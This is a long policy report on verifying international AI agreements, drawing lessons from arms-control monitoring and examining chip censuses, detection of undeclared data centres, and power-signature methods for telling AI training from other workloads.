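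The monitors at Votkinsk would probably have missed the violation even if inspections had continued after 2001. A different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed the 9M729, which looked much like other missiles that Novator was allowed to make. A wagon scanner could have measured the missile's length but not its range. Inspectors might have done better if they had been allowed to visit Novator's factories or receive telemetry from every cruise missile test.

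### Authority, access or the wish to comply

The table compares the five monitoring arrangements. The 9M729 is left out because there were no inspectors for it to get past.

| Case | What monitors could do | What they could see | Force behind them | Did the limits hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo, 1994–95 | "Control" the guns on paper, but mostly watch them | Some of the guns at known sites | NATO air strikes, if the UN agreed | For several months, then no |
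| Bosnia after Dayton | Compel storage | Weapons throughout the country | About 60,000 troops | Mostly |
| Ukraine, 2015–22 | Report | Everything on paper, much less in practice | None | No |
| Sinai since 1982 | Report | All four zones, with escorts | About 1,650 lightly armed soldiers | Mostly |
| Votkinsk and Magna, 1988–2001 | Check what left the gate | The gate and the fence, but not the factory | None | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

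The successful missions did not consistently have more authority than the failed ones. The monitors in Sinai and at the factory gates had almost none, and the limits they watched mostly held. The peacekeepers in Sarajevo had more authority on paper than either, and they lost the guns. IFOR's success suggests that authority helps when there are enough troops to use it, but IFOR is the only such case here, and it came after a peace agreement.

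The access written into their mandates doesn't explain the difference between them either. The mission in Ukraine was promised access to the whole country, while the inspectors at Votkinsk could not enter the factory. It seems to matter more whether the access suits what the inspectors have to check. The inspectors at Votkinsk only needed to know what left the factory, and everything large enough to matter had to pass them. In Ukraine, the weapons could move anywhere along a long front, and armed men could turn the monitors back.

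The parties' wish to comply is the explanation that best fits all five cases, but it would be circular if the only evidence that Egypt and Israel wanted to comply were that they did. Some evidence predates the outcomes. Egypt and Israel helped pay for their own monitors, and Soviet negotiators proposed the scanning system for Votkinsk. In Sarajevo, by contrast, the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, said a few days before the deadline that his side would not withdraw its artillery.

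Force can also change what the parties want. The Bosnian Serbs accepted the ceasefire of February 1994 partly because they feared air strikes, and they became less cooperative when they found they could take hostages. So a party sometimes wishes to comply only because it expects to lose more by cheating.

Five cases cannot settle how much each factor matters. If a feature has nothing to do with success but is present in three of the five cases, there is a one in ten chance that those are the three that succeeded. With seven unrelated features like this, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about even.

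The cases also weren't chosen at random. States usually invite unarmed observers when they already expect an agreement to hold, and send soldiers when they don't. A better outcome in Sinai than in Sarajevo therefore doesn't show that sending soldiers makes an agreement more likely to fail.

The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims than for proving them. Sinai and Votkinsk show that limits can hold for many years even when monitors cannot enforce them. Sarajevo shows that monitors may not control weapons even when their mandate says they do. If the other side is willing to seize monitors, as the Serbs were, putting more people next to the weapons can make the limits harder to enforce.

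## Accounting for AI chips and data centres

Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell banned missiles from permitted ones by measuring them. A training run has no length or weight, so negotiators of an AI agreement have to decide what monitors could count or measure instead. Whether monitors can verify compliance depends heavily on how the negotiators word the rule.

| Rule | What monitors have to establish | What a count of chips can settle |
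|---|---|---|
| A state may have only a set number of AI chips | How many chips of each type it has, at declared sites and anywhere else | Almost everything, if the count misses no chips |
| No training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP | Which chips worked together, how fast and for how long | Which sites are too small to break the rule |
| States must declare every run above 10^26 FLOP | The same, and whether each large run matches a declaration | The largest number of undeclared runs that could have taken place |
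| Nobody may train AI at a particular site | What kind of work every chip there is doing, at all times | Nothing, unless the site has no AI chips |

Of these rules, a cap on chips is the most like a cap on tanks. The ban on training at a single site is the hardest to check, because even an hour's training on a few chips would break it. Counting chips can partly verify compliance with the rules based on 10^26 FLOP, and some arithmetic shows to what extent.

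### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is

total FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that rate it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit of measurement, has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18. At that rate, they need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

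| Chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Share of a year's computing that one run would use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 | Cannot finish in a year |
| 5,000 | 579 | Cannot finish in a year |
| 10,000 | 289 | 79% |
| 30,000 | 96 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 8% |

The last column matters for "compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, monitors check the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. To rule out such a run, an operator with 10,000 chips has to account for a little over a fifth of the year's chip-hours, and one with 100,000 chips has to account for more than 92%.

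A chip count without a registry rules out much less. At 40% utilisation, a run that must finish within a year needs about 7,900 chips. Even at 100%, which nobody achieves, it needs about 3,170. Monitors can therefore ignore a site with 2,000 chips, as long as it isn't working with other sites and the run can't go on for several years. A count would also be enough to rule out such a run in most countries, but not in either of the two states in the 10^26 agreement, which both have far more chips than the run needs.

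These figures depend on assumptions that the agreement would have to specify. If an operator reached 60% utilisation, 10,000 chips would need only 193 days, so monitors who assume 40% could miss a violation by a well-run site. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given cluster could achieve as an unsolved research problem. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the agreement has to specify how to count each kind. Newer chips are faster, with Nvidia's B200 equal to about two and a half H100s, so monitors have to record the type of each chip as well as the number.

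### Taking a census of chips

Scher and Thiergart think states could start physical inspections immediately, because counting chips needs access to buildings and little new technology.

The census would start with supply records, since very few companies make these chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, puts the share of the most advanced AI chips that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures at about 90%. Monitors could compare the factories' output with the designers' sales and then with what each buyer says it has. For any one buyer,

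chips that should be on site = chips bought − chips resold − chips scrapped.

This sum revealed a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports used in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI treats the case as uncertain. But an investigator can use it to decide where to ask questions, and finding it did not require looking inside a computer.

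Supply records don't show where chips go after the first buyer resells them. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, therefore recommends that the US government require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. An international register could work the same way.

The operator would then list every chip's serial number, along with the server and rack that hold it. Serial numbers make it much harder to count the same chip at two sites, especially if monitors visit both on the same day. They also let monitors track a chip that the operator sends away for repair.

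During a visit, monitors would count the racks and choose servers at random for the operator's staff to open, using the same sampling arithmetic as for tank bases. A matching serial number shows only that the label is right. To check that the chip is genuine and works, monitors could ask the staff to run a short standard test, then compare the chip's speed with what that model should achieve.

A count of chips can go out of date as quickly as a count of tanks. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes an order for 2,400 chips, even though the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to leave cameras behind, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in the building. Cameras at the doors would probably catch someone removing whole servers, which are heavy. Individual chips are small, so the racks would need seals as well,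 and inspectors would have to check the seals and cameras for tampering on every visit.

The chips could also report their location. Each would hold a secret digital key and use it to sign replies to messages from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must have come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Inspectors could therefore learn roughly where a chip is without entering the building. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. CNAS suggests that chip designers offer a software version, which would let an owner show that a chip is not in China. Scher and Thiergart expect that a version able to withstand a hostile state would require more secure chips or a second processor attached to existing ones.

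Monitors can best check a data centre's design during construction, before the roof is on. Nuclear inspectors also check the plans of reactors and other plants during construction. Monitors could compare the building with its declared plans, look for undeclared rooms and exits, and record how much power and cooling it can supply. Power and cooling limit how many chips the building can run, regardless of what its operator declares. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, a building with 15 megawatts could run about 10,000 chips of the same kind.

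### Looking for undeclared sites

Monitors would need other methods to find undeclared data centres, and satellite imagery is the easiest to start with.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), tested what ordinary satellite photographs can show. The photographs were very good for following construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines where the company had applied for permits for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after complaints. In both cases the pictures corrected an operator's account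 of a site whose location was already known.

Observation from outside is less useful for measuring how much computing a finished site can do. Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting the fans and chillers outside. For Colossus, this gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, or about 130,000 to 330,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The difference of 200,000 chips is enough to violate the 10^26 rule many times.

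FAS considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings and have no obvious features. Yet a site with 10,000 chips, which could finish a forbidden run in 289 days, needs only about 15 megawatts.

Thermal images help a little more. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a warm roof and active cooling towers show that a building is running. But factories of the same size also give off heat, and the image doesn't show what produces it.

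Electricity companies know which customers use 15 megawatts day and night, so monitors with access to their records could compare those customers with the declared sites. Steady demand from a building with no obvious industry would justify a visit. However, a government could try to hide a site by keeping it out of the records or by building its own power plant, though satellites might see the plant. Customs declarations and suppliers' accounts could also reveal large purchases of transformers, cooling equipment and network switches. Each purchase could have an innocent explanation, so the evidence is stronger when several are delivered to the same address.

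Public information is far from complete, even when companies have little to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems compiled from public data, and estimates that these make up only 10–20% of those in existence. Intelligence agencies would find more, but how many more is secret.

The people who build and run a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. If each has a 1% chance of telling someone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 87% with 200 people and about 39% with 50. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and nearly ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state that chose 50 trusted people would reduce both the number of potential whistleblowers and the chance that each one talks, and in a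 police state that chance could be far below 1%.

No single one of these methods would reliably find a site with 10,000 chips. If monitors used them together, a violator would have to hide the building, the power, the purchases and the staff at once, which costs more and takes longer as the site gets larger. Monitors can therefore be much more confident that a state has no secret site the size of Colossus than that it has no secret site a twentieth of that size.

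### How the main proposals compare

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit set out the basic design that most later proposals share. Monitors would follow chips through the supply chain, the chips would occasionally record their work, and inspectors would repeat parts of that work to check the records. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed a broader range of methods, including inspections of chip factories and AI developers, location tracking for chips, and chips that would report unauthorised use.

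Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow, hidden buildings may be hard to find, and many small sites could work together as one large one. After locating the chips, monitors would set aside the sites that are too small to matter and check what the others are doing. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with enough access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

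Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. The six layers are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so that the system would still work if one failed. For now, only the three that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement.

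Harack and colleagues are hopeful about rules on data centres but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A state that refuses to let rivals near its drones might still accept monitors at a data centre, so an agreement could leave the drones out. Harack and colleagues also recommend funding research now to make verification cheaper and less of a security risk later.

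The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs in FLOP, and monitors would track the chips and check their use. The treaty would also ban dangerous research, which is much harder to observe because a few people can do it in an office with no unusual equipment.

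**Plan A** is the most detailed of these proposals and the most optimistic about finding chips. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in 2026 as *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. The United States and China would jointly supervise chip production, locate all existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Chip factories and buyers would have to register, accept inspections and get permission to resell. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules with those for addictive medicines.

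The plan's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, argues that this is possible because most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. No one has tried such a search.

A gap of 1.5% might still be too large. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had computing power equivalent to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. 1.5% of that is 30,000 H100s, enough to break the 10^26 rule in about 96 days. To leave fewer than 7,900 unaccounted for, monitors would have to find more than 99.6%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would take more than a decade to produce an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. So accounting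 for 98.5% of chips might be enough to prevent a secret race but not to verify every large run.

Plan A also includes one measure that goes beyond observation to control. It would eventually equip the chips with cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Two states that refused this measure could still adopt the registration, inspections and audits, which do not depend on it.

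| Proposal | What observers do | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Count chips, watch them with cameras and check declared work | Governments give wide access and the supply chain is secure |
| Baker and colleagues | Combine evidence from chips, attached devices, staff and intelligence | Researchers solve the technical problems, or enough insiders talk |
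| Harack and colleagues | Check declared work in data centres, with special hardware | States invest early and leave the most sensitive military devices out |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Track chips and check how operators use them | The United States and China lead, and legal bans stop dangerous research |
| AI Futures Project | Audit chip factories, buyers and licensed data centres | Nearly all chips are traceable and monitoring equipment is ready in one to two years |

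### Training spread over many small sites

All of these proposals are harder to carry out if a state can divide a large training run among many data centres. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might take part. Twenty such sites would together have 100,000 chips and could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Based on the figures for Colossus, each site would use about 7.5 megawatts, which is easy to overlook.

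In practice, the chips would spend more time waiting because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. If utilisation fell from 40% to 10%, the run would take 116 days. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at only about 0.1% of the size of a leading model's, even though it used AI chips. If a leading run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the decentralised run would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about one two-hundredth of the threshold. Ordinary phones and laptops are less of a worry. Plan A's forecasters think training one leading model would take 5–10% of all those in the world, and no government could use that many in secret.

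The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies with large data centres have had little reason to spread training across several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that power shortages at single sites may push them to do so. If that happens, their engineers would improve distributed training methods for lawful reasons, and a violator could use those improvements.

One reply is to count chips wherever they are and treat computations that feed into the same model as one run. Monitors then also need to visit smaller sites, which makes the regime more expensive and harder for companies to accept. But a registered chip is no easier to misuse at a small site than at a large one.

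Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link would be enough to answer text requests because the answers are short. But training across groups requires exchanging updates to the whole model. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets) and each takes one byte, sending one full update at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. The treaty would require the host to install the limits, and monitors would still only observe, by checking the cables.

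How well this works depends on how little data a training run needs to exchange. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange much less, but nobody has shown how they perform on the largest models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work gives progress in distributed training and progress in algorithms as the two reasons why indirect methods of checking chips are hard to make reliable against a determined violator.

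### Chips that are already missing

A census would also have to include existing chips that nobody has counted properly. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China in violation of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total. If all 660,000 worked together, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five days, but they have many owners, so this is unlikely.

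Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips reported missing outside China in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allowed for undiscovered cases. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and how much each sold. The two methods gave fairly close medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10–80%, and based the central figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

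Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total in Epoch AI's main list. One is Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though they explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China. A few big operations may do most of the smuggling, or investigators may mostly notice the big ones. The second would be worse for a census, because small shipments would then make up more of the missing chips.

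A defender of the census could reply that these chips are hidden from the United States but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal inside China, so under an agreement Beijing could find most of them and declare them. It might well want to, if declaring them made them lawful to use. But 400,000 and 1.2 million smuggled chips are both well within Epoch AI's range, so if China declared 400,000, American officials would have no good way of telling whether another 800,000 were missing from the declaration.

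This is also a reason to doubt the 98.5% in Plan A. Customer records show who bought a chip from Nvidia, but smuggling begins after that sale. Registration and factory inspections could work far better for chips made from now on, and the old chips will matter less as they wear out and newer ones outnumber them. A census that began today would therefore be least reliable in its first few years.

### A limit that weakens with time

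Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. Researchers have often put *g* at around 3, although AI companies rarely publish the rates they see. At that rate, the model would need about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. The price of a given amount of computing is also falling as chips get cheaper, by 30% a year according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training such a model by more than a factor of four each year.

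Monitors could verify just as easily that no one had made an undeclared training run above the 10^26 FLOP limit, even as developers trained increasingly dangerous models below it. The number of runs to check would also grow. Epoch AI projects that between about 10 and 80 notable models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by 2027, depending on how fast the industry grows.

Lowering the limit every year would make violations harder to detect, because smaller training runs need fewer chips. At 40% utilisation, about 100 H100s could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would fit in a few racks and use about 150 kilowatts, so satellites and power records would be almost no help in finding them. Universities and ordinary companies own clusters of that size, and monitors would have to visit them all.

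*Introducing Plan A* accepts that verification would eventually fail for this reason. It concludes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. The plan includes some easy measures to delay that point, such as favouring larger models over the search for better algorithms, but it treats the agreement as a way to gain a decade or two.

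## Telling AI training from other work by power use

Monitors who have found a data centre's chips still need to know what the chips are doing. Electricity use is one of the few things they could measure without touching the computers or reading the operator's data. In several 2026 studies, researchers tested whether power use can distinguish AI training from other work. The results were good when nobody tried to hide anything and mixed when somebody did, but none of the studies measured a whole data centre.

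### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same cycle for weeks. The chips first calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, which takes a lot of power. They then have to combine their results before any of them can continue, and they draw less power while they exchange data. Each cycle takes about a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations of data-centre power that the computing phase fills 55–80% of each cycle and that power drops by about 30% for the rest of it. Swings of this size are large enough to worry grid operators.

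Inference uses power less regularly than training. Requests arrive at random, and at every step the server adds new ones to its current batch and drops those it has finished. Reading a user's prompt causes a short burst of heavy computation, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. In the simulations, power use fluctuated more during inference than during training overall, but the fluctuations were not concentrated at any one frequency.

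A chip training alone doesn't have to wait for other chips, so the once-a-second swing in power nearly disappears. On one Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only a few watts in about 370. A monitor close to the chip can instead look for the optimiser update, a step in training but not inference, when the chip applies the adjustments to the model. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly.

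Training also takes more energy for the same amount of text. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as running the text through the model, so training takes about three times as much as inference (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). This difference is hard to disguise, but to use it directly, a monitor must know how much text the chips processed.

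### Measuring at the chip

The cheapest instruments are those already built into the chips. Nvidia's chips measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy they are, and Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine models of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to judge whether each 30-second stretch was training. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the stretches that were not training. When they left one model of chip out of the examples, the classifier was still at least 99% accurate on that model's recordings of ordinary work. Monitors could therefore probably use the classifier on a new model of chip without first recording examples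 from it.

The classifier requires data on how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running non-training work on one type of chip, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was within the range typical of training. A monitor who took a single snapshot could easily confuse training with other work.

The operator controls the software that passes on the power readings, which is a serious weakness. A cloud company checking its customers can trust the readings because the customers don't control the host computer, but a treaty monitor checking the company or its government can't trust them unless the chip has secure hardware that signs each reading. Such hardware would be compatible with observation-only inspection because it would only report, but it does not exist yet.

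An outside meter avoids this problem and may detect more power use. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power use at the wall and compared it with the chip's own readings. The two agreed well during ordinary work. Some of the disguised training jobs made the rest of the computer work much harder. It drew 180–230 watts that the chip's readings did not include, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

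Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe is a coil of wire that picks up the current's magnetic field, so it does not rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data, whereas labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

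The probe does not register changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it cannot follow the once-a-second swing directly. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update made training stand out most.

They measured the current about ten million times a second, but the classifier was still about 95% accurate when they reduced the rate by a factor of 256. A slower instrument would cost less and could also reveal less to spies. Other researchers have recovered details of a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables, so a host would have good reason to insist on the slowest instrument that still works.

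There are reasons to be cautious about the 97%. Each recording contained a single job running in a loop, and the inference jobs only read prompts and never wrote answers. In his own later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried two versions of the classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One version labelled all the prompt-reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson used a much smaller AI model and a different measuring set-up, so this was not a direct repeat of the original experiment, but the results suggest that monitors would have to adjust a classifier to each site's equipment and work.

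### Following a rhythm that drifts

Clamping a probe to every chip in a large cluster would be expensive and would bring monitors very close to the operator's equipment. Kimpson and colleagues therefore studied a single meter on the power supply of a rack or a whole building. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. Its main job, either training or inference, takes 90% of the power used for AI. Small training jobs take the rest in both cases, so the task is to tell whether the main job is training.

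The rhythm drifts, which makes it harder to detect. Each cycle lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole cluster for seconds to hours. A simple test for a strong rhythm at one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm varied by about 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a better method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

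1. Cut the readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that piece, and take the logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is high only if one frequency stands out from the others.
4. Choose one frequency for each piece to form a path through the five minutes. The best path has the highest total contrast after subtracting one point for every step up or down the list of frequencies between one piece and the next.
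5. Divide the best path's total by 36, and flag the five minutes if this score is above a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

(sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps) / 36.

Without the penalty for steps, the program could pick whichever frequency happened to be strongest in each piece, and random noise would score well. With the penalty, the path can still follow a slow drift if the beat is strong enough, but jumping around lowers its score. There are 23^36 possible paths, too many to try one by one, so the program works through the pieces in order and keeps only the best path so far to each of the 23 frequencies. In one example without a main training run, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

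At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught every undisguised training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and still caught 96% at the largest drift tested. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% when each reading covered a full second, because averaging smoothed out most of a one-second cycle. Ordinary billing data covers much longer periods and would not show the rhythm at all.

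Some of these predictions about a real data centre are better founded than others. The simulated training follows published measurements of AI power use, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the model of inference and have not checked it against real data. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, monitors will get more false alarms. Inference could well be more regular at a site that processes large batches of text overnight, or has a group of servers that only process prompts. The researchers plan a trial with real multi-chip training but don't yet have the equipment.

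The method also covers only training in which all the chips work in step. Researchers are developing ways to train across scattered sites that exchange data less often, so the power draw may rise and fall more slowly or have no regular cycle. Operators may also install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the grid. Monitors would then need another meter between that equipment and the chips.

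### When the operator hides the training

Each of these teams also tried to make training look like something else, as an operator might. The table shows the hardest cases they found.

| Study | Detection of the hardest cases | What improved it | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43–87% | Learning from examples of the same disguise: 100% | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88% | An extra check for the dip during the update: at least 98% | Training 28–69% slower, across four disguises |
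| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | 27% of five-minute records | Watching for a day: 87% of runs | 93% more computing for the same result |

Rahman and Tajdari got their worst results when the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier in detail. Under a treaty, operators may normally have this knowledge. Governments usually insist on examining any instrument that another country brings in, as the escorts did under the INF treaty, and would be reluctant to accept accusations based on a secret program's output. Rahman and Tajdari treat such knowledge as a disaster for the regime, as if the operator had stolen the monitor's software. Kimpson and colleagues make the safer assumption that the operator knows the method and the threshold.

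They tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. In 43 of these, the method still flagged at least 95% of the five-minute records. The strongest disguise, which they tested separately, kept 73% of the records from being flagged.

A large training run lasts for weeks, so monitors have many chances to catch it. But a day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would produce about three false alarms daily. Monitors therefore need a way to combine evidence across periods instead of acting on every flag.

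Kimpson and colleagues do this by multiplication. For each period, they work out *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest periods that scored at least as high. They then turn it into a factor,

1 / (2√*p*).

A period that would be in the top 1% at an honest site gets a factor of 5, and a typical honest period gets about 0.7. The program multiplies the factors together through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five top-1% periods in a row are enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125.

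The factors average 1 at an honest site, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000 dollars, however long the game lasts. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.1% per test if the periods are independent and the real site resembles the simulated one.

Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the rest, because in almost all of the undetected runs the product did not tend to grow. The 87% is an average over runs with different natural rhythms. An operator who worked out which runs escape detection might be able to produce one, so monitors should not treat 87% as a guaranteed minimum.

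The strongest disguise does not slow the chips down, but it makes the model learn less from the same amount of computing. In a trial with a small language model, the disguised run needed 93% more computing than an undisguised one to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more, and the day-long test detected each simulated run that used it within six hours.

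If hiding a run takes 93% more computing, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than one from an open run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run that takes 30,000 chips 96 days in the open would take 185 days if hidden, giving monitors nearly twice as long to find it by other means. But the extra computing may not deter a government that badly wants the model. If better algorithms cut the computing required by a factor of three each year, about seven months of progress would offset the increase. The trial model had only 30 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model, so the increase at full scale is unknown.

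### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose monitors meter 500 sites, of which 499 are honest and one is hiding a forbidden run with the strongest disguise. The monitors must restart the day-long test every morning because the running product tends to shrink at an honest site. If they let the test run for months, a training run that started late would take a long time to bring the product back up.

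On an average day, the violator produces 0.87 alarms and the honest sites together produce 499 × 0.001, or about 0.5. The share of alarms that are real is

0.87 / (0.87 + 0.499) ≈ 64%.

The honest sites would produce about 180 false alarms a year, or one every two days. An international inspectorate could manage that many, since the IAEA carried out more than ten times as many inspections in 2018.

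The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%. At 0.44%, the 499 honest sites would produce about 800 false alarms a year, and only 28% of the alarms on an average day would be real. The share of real alarms over the year also falls if the violator trains for only part of it. A 96-day run would produce about 84 real alarms, which would be only 31% of the year's total even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

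Monitors can learn more by checking whether alarms repeat at the same site. If false alarms occur at random, alarms on two consecutive days at the same honest site would happen only about once every five or six years across all 499 sites. A hidden run that the method can detect would probably trigger it on most days. Repeated alarms at one site are therefore strong evidence of a regular rhythm in its power use, but much weaker evidence of training, since a faulty controller could also produce the same pattern every day.

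Monitors would therefore need more than a right to read the meter. They would have to own it, choose where it goes and confirm that it covers every supply line. To set the alarm threshold for a site, they would need recordings from periods when they knew what it was running. After an alarm, they would need the right to ask what was running at the time, check the job records, inspect equipment that might cause a regular cycle and request a rerun of part of the recorded work. A mandate could include all this without giving monitors control. Without these rights, monitors would get about 180 false alarms a year and could not tell them from real ones.

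### Looking for undeclared work

Monitors could also check whether the chip is doing what the operator declared, rather than try to recognise training. Kimpson tested this on one H200, using the same kind of probe as Gargiulo and Kulp. His program learned only from recordings of the declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

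This approach has an advantage over the others because monitors do not have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The operator has to make the training look like the declared work, which is harder than making it look like something other than training.

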